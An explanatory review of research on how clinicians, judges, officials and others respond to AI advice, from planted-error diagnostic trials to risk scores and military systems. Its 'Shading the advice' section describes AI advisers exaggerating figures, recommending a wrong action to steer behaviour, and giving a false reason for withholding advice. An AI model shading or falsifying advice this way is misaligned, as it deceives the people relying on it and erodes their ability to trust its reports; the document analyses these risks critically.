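*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) decides when to show advice by estimating how much it would reduce the person's own expected error. Knowing when the machine is more accurate isn't quite enough, because the person may ignore good advice or misuse it. If advice can be shown in only a limited number of cases, the best rule shows it where the expected reduction is largest and never where it would be negative. In existing data on fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% when they always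 saw it. With the learned rule, which showed advice in up to 30% of cases, they were right about 81% of the time.

In two new studies with 545 people, Giacchetta and colleagues compared this rule with letting people request advice themselves. The rule did better on noisy images (80% against 77%) but not on emails (82% against 83%). On emails, people followed advice 96% of the time when they had asked for it and 85% when the system had volunteered it. A compliance rate measured under one arrangement may therefore be wrong for another.

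### Shading the advice

A system that can predict how people will discount its advice can exaggerate the advice to compensate. Suppose a manager expects demand of 100 units, the system estimates 120, and the manager always plans for the midpoint between their own figure and the one the system reports. Reporting 120 would lead the manager to plan for 110, so the system would have to report 140 for the manager to plan for 120.

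*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) derives how much an adviser should exaggerate when the client may also consult a personal AI assistant. If the assistant says 110 and the manager weighs all three figures equally, the adviser should report 150. The same formula applies whether the adviser's target is the truth or some objective of its own. In an experiment with 69 participants, final forecasts were more accurate when the advice was shifted, without the participants' knowledge, to offset the assistant's error than when it was honest.

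That result makes shading tempting even for a well-meaning designer. But a manager who trusted the figure of 140 and followed it exactly would overshoot by 20. Managers who discovered the shading would have reason to discount the advice more, and the system would then have to exaggerate further.

Chen and colleagues say that their system does not seek to change the person's own policy. However, their model only treats that policy as fixed, which does not rule out manipulation. Suppose that only a left turn is useful to the driver in the earlier example, who obeys "turn left" 40% of the time and "turn right" 10% of the time. Recommending right produces a left turn in 56% of cases, compared with 50% for giving no advice and 40% for honestly recommending left. An algorithm that maximises reward would therefore recommend the wrong turn, even if it had the option of giving no advice.

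Designers can prevent a system from distorting its advice to steer people by limiting what it can tell them. Noti and Chen separate the model that calculates a risk score from the program that decides whether to show it. The model is trained only to be accurate, not to push people towards a decision. The program can still steer people by choosing which scores to withhold, but it cannot change the scores.

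Disclosure works better in the two-plan example, where silence would withhold a useful recommendation. The system could explain that A is better for someone who will finish both steps and B is safer for anyone who might not. The person can then choose, and may know their own intentions better than the system. This explanation takes longer to read than a single instruction, and some people will overestimate their diligence.

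Withholding some advice, and telling people in advance that this may happen, can also make some people more likely to accept the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions. One group learned in advance that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, and twice saw the message "No advice available." The other group always received advice. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among participants who rated themselves as financially expert, acceptance of that advice was 53.3% in the first group and 38.2% in the second. Among the rest, it was 68.1% in the first group and 73.4% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant.

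The always-advised group is an imperfect comparison because, instead of the two silences, it received suggestions that often meant switching between equally good options, which may have irritated participants. The explanation for the silences was also false, since Wolczynski and colleagues had chosen the silent decisions at random. An adviser can apparently get confident users to comply more by giving a false reason for its silence.

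## What trials with clinicians show

Clinicians know more about their task than the students and online workers in most experiments on advice, and their mistakes have worse consequences. Both facts might make them harder for a machine to mislead. Researchers first tested this with written cases and stored images and have since studied advisory systems in working clinics.

### Errors that researchers planted

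*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, which included how to evaluate a model's output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from short written descriptions. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations for the same six cases, but the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of them. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and all the doctors could use ordinary reference sources.

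According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their final choice and sensible next steps. Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 11.6 percentage points. The headline result is the adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

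The raw gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores. The adjusted gap is a statistical model's estimate of what that difference would have been if the groups had been alike in other things that affect scores, such as the doctors' experience. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but with only 22 doctors in each, one group can easily end up with stronger diagnosticians. An adjusted gap larger than the raw one suggests that the group with flawed advice had some such advantage, which hid part of the effect. The adjusted gap was also larger for the doctors' first-choice diagnoses. These were right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, a raw gap of 14.4 points, compared with an adjusted gap of 18.3.

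These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the group given flawed recommendations also received three correct ones. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the adjusted gap on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some doctors never saw the errors. Warning cues may recover part of the loss. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a study of 72 doctors, those who saw such cues scored 7.6 points higher.

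Qazi and colleagues had no group working without AI, so part of their gap may reflect help that the second group missed rather than harm from the errors. An older experiment by Jabbour and colleagues did measure unaided accuracy, and it showed that wrong advice can leave clinicians less accurate than no advice. Clinicians got 73.0% of diagnoses right on their own, McKnight's Senior Living reports. Their accuracy rose 2.9 points with a standard AI model and fell 11.3 points with one that the researchers had deliberately biased.

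Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of very experienced radiologists less than that of the others. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The experiment had only 27 readers, and its design encouraged trust by making the suggestions for the first ten mammograms all correct. Of the remaining 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

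### A working model's own mistakes

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a real model and did not alter its errors. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this percentage to know whether a sample holds enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The experts first worked without the model, then repeated the task two weeks later with its estimates on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because some came from datasets unlike its training data.

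With the model's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the timer, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The results were less favourable for the decision that depends on the estimate, which is whether the sample passes the 25% threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of 560 judgements, an expert changed their answer to agree with the model. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report those 38 cases as a 7% rate of automation bias.

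Both results can be true at once. An expert who moves from 60% to 50% when the truth is 45% becomes more accurate, but the decision stays the same because the estimate hasn't crossed the threshold. Another who moves from 24% to 26% when the truth is 23% loses little accuracy but crosses the threshold and makes the wrong decision.

The 7% figure is hard to interpret. The model may not have caused some of the switches, because people who judge the same image twice often give different answers, and no group repeated the task without the model. But the 560 judgements include many in which the model was right or the expert was initially wrong, so the rate must have been higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the model was wrong.

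Rosbach and colleagues also looked for anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a figure one has seen. They modelled each final estimate as a weighted mixture of the expert's first estimate (0.55) and the AI's (0.44). Giving the AI's estimate a weight near one half is often sensible and is not a bias in itself. A more troubling result is that experts still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though less far.

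The timer raised the weight given to the model from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 harmful switches both with and without the timer, but with it the resulting estimates were further from the truth (27.8 points against 19.4). That difference is only suggestive because there were so few cases. More experienced experts relied on the model less, which would also have made them slower to accept its good advice.

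At least one trial in real consultations found good evidence that doctors did not copy a chatbot's assessments wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that patients used before they saw a specialist. A classifier given the doctors' notes did no better than chance at telling whether the chatbot had been involved. But the notes would have looked much the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot's assessments altogether.

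### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest success comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

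Radiologists using the AI software detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with the software, but the difference was not statistically significant. These cancers matter most for judging a screening programme because they include the ones it missed. Interim results had shown a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload.

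The software in the trial advised radiologists, but it also decided how to spend their time and, for most women, replaced a second reader. The result therefore supports the whole arrangement, but does not show how much of the gain came from radiologists following the marks on the screen.

### Three studies of one adviser in Kenya

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers treat most patients. Clinical officers have three years of academic training and a year's internship, and they diagnose and prescribe on their own, though they are not doctors. Since 2024, Penda's clinical officers have had AI Consult, an advisory system that sends a patient's notes, without identifying details, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns comments.

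In the 2024 version, an officer had to press a button to get advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which officers had done so. The panel judged that 115 of the responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation. Officers adopted 67 of these 115 (58%) at least in part, but acted on beneficial advice only 22% of the time.

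That comparison probably exaggerates the problem. Agweyu and colleagues reviewed the responses that the panel had flagged as major safety concerns. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer follows such advice by changing nothing, whereas good advice usually requires a change. The gap may therefore reflect busy people's reluctance to revise their notes more than any attraction to bad advice. The study also had no control group. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had been harmed.

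The 2025 version checks the notes automatically whenever an officer finishes a section and moves on. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers a comment that the officer can ignore, and a red pop-up stays until the officer acknowledges it. Penda gave this version to half of its clinicians, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Independent doctors reviewed the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

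In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff of Penda and OpenAI carried out the study. The reviewing doctors saw only the written record, so a clinician who gave the same care but wrote it up more fully would get better ratings.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of the same version, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failures included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to emergency care, a missed diagnosis or a death within 14 days. The failure rate was 2.2% with AI Consult and 2.0% without it, but after adjustment the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio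 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

Here the adjustment reverses the direction of the result. The two groups drew very different numbers of patients from each clinic. The Pipeline clinic, for instance, supplied 585 patients to the control group and only 90 to the other group. If patients at some clinics do worse regardless of who treats them, the raw rates mix the effect of the clinic with the effect of the tool. The statistical model adjusts for differences between clinics and between officers, but its confidence interval still includes zero effect.

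The trial could have missed a real benefit, because its designers chose a sample large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, which is a large effect to expect from an adviser. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Reviewers rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly in the AI group, but Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that officers used antibiotics more correctly or treated high blood pressure more often. AI Consult may have improved the records more than the care, though some of these comparisons involved few patients.

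### Good advice that goes unused

Officers in the randomised trial often did not fully follow the tool's advice. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed 19.5% of these alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The panel judged that 72% of the officers' responses to the alerts were not clinically justified. Officers may have had unrecorded reasons for some of those responses, but probably not for most of them.

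In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial with 50 American doctors, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to an LLM barely improved doctors' diagnoses. Doctors who could use the LLM alongside their normal resources had a median score of 76% per vignette, compared with 74% for doctors with only the normal resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

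A vignette makes the AI look better than it would in practice, because somebody has already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts. The trial also dates from late 2023, when few doctors had much practice with chatbots. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites later work in which doctors may have gained more, after training in AI or when the software was part of a collaborative routine. But Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone, much as Vaccaro and colleagues found for people in general.

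Patients who consult a chatbot themselves make even less use of its medical knowledge. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three LLMs, and a control group used their usual sources, such as a search engine.

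When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, and people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. People with an LLM did not do better than the control group on either question.

In the conversations, users left out symptoms that the model needed, and they did not always recognize the right condition when the model mentioned it, often among several wrong ones. A doctor knows which details to report and which suggestions are implausible. The participants were acting out someone else's illness, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms more or less fully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

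### Loss of skill through disuse

An AI adviser that helps clinicians now could weaken their ability to check its advice later. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after.

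In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterward. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* put the conclusion in its headline, but the study cannot establish it. Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. No comparable group of doctors went through the same months without the software. Detection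 with the software switched on was 25.3%, also lower than before its introduction, which is odd if the only thing that changed was the doctors' unaided skill.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. Perhaps the doctors had come to expect the software's highlights and looked less carefully without them. A lapse of attention would harm patients as much as a loss of skill, but it would be easier to reverse. A trial that withdrew the software from randomly chosen doctors and followed them for longer could distinguish between the two explanations.

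The Kenyan officers seemed to improve as they used AI Consult. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits in which an officer's first attempt set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. The officers may have become better clinicians, or they may just have learned to write notes that set off fewer alerts. One reason to expect learning is that AI Consult comments on work the officer has already done, whereas the colonoscopy software highlights growths while the doctor is still looking for them.

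### What separates the helpful cases from the harmful ones

The studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference matters. The most obvious difference is how often the adviser was wrong. Qazi and colleagues made half of the recommendations wrong in one group, and Dratsch and colleagues made 30% wrong after the first ten images. In Kenya, reviewers found potential harm in 7.8% of the 2024 version's responses and judged about 4% of the later red alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

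Wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study by 36.8 percentage points. By a rough calculation, that lowers their accuracy across all images by 11 points when 30% of suggestions are wrong. If only 5% were wrong, the drop would be 1.8 points, which a modest benefit from the correct suggestions could outweigh. For inexperienced readers, the drops are 18 and 3 points. The calculation assumes that people react to rare errors as they do to common ones, but they are likely to be less alert when errors are rare.

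Planted errors also differ in kind from a model's own errors. A researcher can plant an error in a case that doctors would otherwise have got right, which makes the harm easy to measure. A model's own errors may occur in cases that are hard for everyone, or repeat a mistake the clinician has already made, as many did in Kenya. Such errors change the outcome less, but they are harder for the clinician to notice. Experiments with planted errors therefore help show what can happen when the model is wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often patients are harmed as a result.

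It also matters how easily clinicians can check the advice. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Njeri thought he had a cold until a yellow alert noted his high heart rate and suggested checking his heart. Njeri heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri could check the alert without having to trust the software, because listening to a baby's chest takes a minute. A doctor given a fluent but wrong diagnosis may have to work through the whole case again to find the flaw. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to check.

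The same advice can also succeed or fail depending on when it arrives. Penda first considered running AI Consult only when a patient left the room for the laboratory or the pharmacy. In testing, officers had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the check to the moment an officer finishes a section of the notes. Early versions also raised a red alert for almost any gap in a patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have taken more time than the clinics had, so Penda made the alerts less sensitive before officers learned to ignore them. Penda also prioritized speed over the deeper reasoning of slower models, because officers could not use advice that came after they had made up their minds.

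## What happens when officials, judges and analysts receive AI advice

A clinician who reads a sepsis alert and the engineers who built it both want the patient to recover. But judges and officials often have aims that the designers of their software left out, such as mercy towards the young. When a judge rejects advice, an observer cannot tell from the decision alone whether the judge got the facts wrong or was pursuing one of those other aims.

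### Risk scores in Virginia's courts

A criminal risk assessment is a score, calculated from court and police records, that ranks people by how likely they are to commit another crime. In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using an algorithm to decide who waits for trial in jail could cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the number of people held. But courts that adopt these tools generally leave the final decision to a judge.

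Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, where courts began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenders, a low score led to a recommendation for diversion, which keeps the person out of jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the upper end of the recommended sentence range. Judges could ignore either recommendation.

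Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who scored just below and just above a cutoff to find out whether the tool's advice influenced judges. These defendants are nearly alike, but only those on one side of the cutoff get the recommendation, so a sudden jump in sentences there is probably the effect of the advice. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their own cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were 34% longer. Still, judges diverted fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended it.

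The scores did not bring the expected benefits. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for scoring with defendants who were not, before and after the change. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, because judges moved prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones. If judges had learned something useful about risk from the scores, this shift should have reduced reoffending, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over the years.

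Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so they get high risk scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable. After Virginia introduced the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences rose by 12%. In simulations where judges always followed the recommendations, the increases were 15 percentage points and 53%. Judges imposed only about a quarter of the extra punishment that the advice implied for young defendants.

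A judge may have predicted the risk correctly and still thought a 20-year-old deserved less prison, but a researcher who counts only reoffending would record many of these lenient sentences as prediction errors. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies overestimated judges' mistakes for this reason, and therefore also overestimated the gains to expect from an algorithm. However, according to the 2024 version of their paper, strict adherence to the algorithm would have reduced incarceration overall, although it would have lengthened sentences for young people.

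Stevenson and Doleac considered two other explanations. The first was that prison might make people more likely to offend later, which would cancel out the benefit of locking up those at highest risk. But they found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The second was that the scores might have been poor predictors. Even a tool they built themselves explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. It could still sort many defendants into higher-risk and lower-risk groups, but judges may already have known most of that information.

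Average sentences for sex offenders fell, even though Virginia had designed the scheme to allow longer sentences for this group and never shorter ones. Judges said in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than detaining someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may shield a judge from political blame for being lenient. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits how people in many offices value a recommendation partly because someone else made it.

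### A randomised trial with bail decisions

In the Virginia study, researchers had to infer the effect of the scores from cutoffs and changes over time. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, 2024) instead reports a randomized trial. A judge received a pretrial risk assessment in some randomly chosen cases and not in others, then decided whether to impose cash bail, money that a defendant must put up to go free before trial.

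These decisions are hard to judge because nobody can observe what a defendant given cash bail would have done if released without it. On the study's measure, cash bail is a mistake if that defendant would have behaved well.

Random assignment avoids part of this problem. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group and the judge releases 700 from each without cash bail. Of those released, 100 go on to commit a crime in the group without scores, compared with 80 in the group with scores. Because the groups were divided at random, about the same number of people in each would offend if released. The other 20 in the second group must be among the defendants who got cash bail, so the scores would have helped the judge identify people who would offend if released.

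In the real trial, the recommendations did not make cash-bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score, or with a large language model, would have made them less accurate. The second result differs from the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found in choices between fixed options, where human-AI pairs usually did worse than the better partner alone. This may be because the judge learned things in court that the score did not include. The finding also comes from only one trial of one instrument.

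*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the literature on risk assessment, likewise concludes that AI aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds large gaps in research on how judges respond to advice and why some respond more than others.

### Faulty scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a test that an ethics board would probably not have approved. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect need an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls, based on hundreds of items in public records. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

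For some time, the database wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what workers did. Its sample of 11,802 calls, from before and after the tool's introduction, excluded calls that the law required workers to investigate, among others.

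The workers took the tool into account when choosing which calls to investigate. Among calls that a correctly working tool would have labelled mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the tool was introduced. The share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county had a limited number of investigators.

The workers also did not follow the scores blindly. Of the calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. For calls that should have had the mandatory label, the size of the error had almost no effect on whether workers investigated. They were about as likely to do so when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when the label appeared. They therefore avoided many of the omission errors that the fault could have caused.

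The evidence on commission errors is weaker. Workers investigated 66% of all calls with a mandatory label and 57% of those that had the label only because of the fault. The difference is modest, but the 57% is not an error rate, because most of the miscalculations were small. The correct score for a call given an 18 might have been 17, and a worker could have had good reasons to investigate it.

The workers protected children because they had evidence that didn't depend on the score, not necessarily because they detected the fault. A worker who hears a caller describe a toddler left alone overnight will probably send someone, whatever the score.

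The correct score is only a prediction, so a worker whose decision agrees with it may still be wrong. Social workers' findings from visits to the families are a better check. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county provided services in more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others. The workers had apparently picked out families with real needs that the displayed score had understated.

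De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why this went so much better than most laboratory experiments. The workers had time to look up the original records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived. Someone hired afterwards might never develop the habit of reading the raw records. The Polish colonoscopy study raised the same worry about doctors.

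The tool displayed a number but not the inputs behind it. If it had listed them, a worker might have noticed a zero next to a family with a long history and caught the fault. The list might equally have reassured workers that they had already seen the relevant facts and did not need to open the records. We can't tell from the study which would have happened.

### Following advice when it fits a stereotype

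The power to reject bad advice also lets a person reject good advice for bad reasons. In "selective adherence", for example, people follow advice when it fits a stereotype and discount it when it doesn't. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for this.

In the first study, 605 people assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants thought the prediction came from an algorithm, and others thought it came from a human expert. Those who thought it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it. This is evidence against the idea that people defer more to algorithms than to human experts, but participants could still have relied too much on both.

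The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found neither automation bias nor selective adherence in their third experiment, which used 1,345 civil servants. They ran it soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using an algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. They may be right, but the evidence for selective adherence still comes only from experiments on members of the public.

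In a study of bail in Kentucky, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, Albright found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide increase in racial disparities, though they could not rule out a moderate one. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the risk scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores.

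An AI adviser that makes equally many mistakes about two groups can still produce unequal results if people follow its advice more often for one group. Suppose a tool wrongly predicts poor performance for 10 out of every 100 teachers in each group, and a school follows 60% of these predictions for minority teachers and 40% for the others. Six in every 100 minority teachers would suffer from a mistake, compared with four in every 100 of the others, and testing the tool alone would not reveal this difference.

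In Allegheny County, unlike in some other places, workers' willingness to follow the mandatory policy did not vary in a way that widened racial gaps. After the tool was introduced, they investigated the cases of a slightly smaller share of black children and a slightly larger share of white children.

### The Home Office tool that recommends cases

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It searches immigration records and recommends which case an enforcement official should consider next, and for what action. IPIC applies written rules and does not learn from data, so it is much simpler than a chatbot. But as with a chatbot's advice, a member of staff has to accept or reject each recommendation.

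The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about the program. In *Automating the hostile environment*, the group reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. It argues that officials with targets to meet and a backlog of cases will accept recommendations because accepting is less work.

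During a dispute over how much of the documents it could withhold, the Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator for data protection and freedom of information, that IPIC provides only recommendations, that staff are encouraged to reject those they think inappropriate, and that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects". Accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because staff still have to enter it in another system. The ICO read the withheld material and accepted this account in its *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024).

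None of these points contradicts Privacy International's claim about explanations. An employer can encourage staff to reject bad recommendations and still make rejecting them slower than accepting them. Also, the regulator was deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret, not how carefully officials review each case.

The two sides also disagree about what the program does. Privacy International says training materials refer to recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the scheme for European Union citizens living in Britain. The Home Office replies that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail, only which case an official should work on next. The ICO agreed with the Home Office. Both descriptions could fit a program that recommends reviewing someone's bail conditions but not what the new conditions should be. Even if IPIC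 only recommends which case to work on next, that choice matters a great deal to a person who may be deported.

Evidence from elsewhere gives Privacy International's argument some support. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who had to type a correction accepted more suggestions, including more wrong ones, but the effect was small. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label, a heavier burden than writing an explanation, yet they still rejected it in about a third of cases. An extra step therefore does not necessarily lead officials to accept advice without scrutiny if they have time and their own sources of information. At the Home Office, the effect would depend on how long officials spend on a case and how often they open the underlying record.

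It is also reasonable to ask officials why they rejected the AI's advice, since their explanations show the people who write the rules where the rules go wrong. But officials who accept the advice record no reasoning, so anyone who later reads the record cannot tell whether an official considered the case for twenty minutes or just clicked a button.

### Identifying aircraft

Military staff often have less time than caseworkers and a stronger reason to act before they are certain. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a simplified military task to about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, who tried to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI or a human analyst.

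People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more experience were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most experience. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short course meant to prevent automation bias might instead move staff from mild distrust to overconfidence. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had all completed 20 hours of AI training, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to gain experience, and those who already knew a lot about AI may have differed in other ways, such as education or interest in technology. Their participants also identified aircraft in an online survey, where they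 risked nothing by being wrong.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the US Army's ground-based Patriot missile system with the US Navy's Aegis, which defends ships. Both can track aircraft and missiles and recommend or carry out an attack. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The report attributes much of the difference between the two systems' records to the organisations that used them, including their training, their doctrine and how much each trusted the automation by default.

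The comparison is useful because it shifts attention away from the individual operator. A soldier who has seconds to respond to a missile alert and has been trained to trust the system is unlikely to question it. But two systems and a handful of incidents are too few to prove this, and a ship at sea faces different traffic from a battery on land.

A more sceptical crew is not always safer. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them as an attacker might. More trust in the system's data could have saved the passengers.

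### Allegations about targeting in Gaza

In *'Lavender'* (2024), published by *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about the army's use of AI in the Gaza war. They described a system called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that a person often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

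The Israeli military denied this, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was a terrorist. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and check that an attack complied with international law and the military's own rules.

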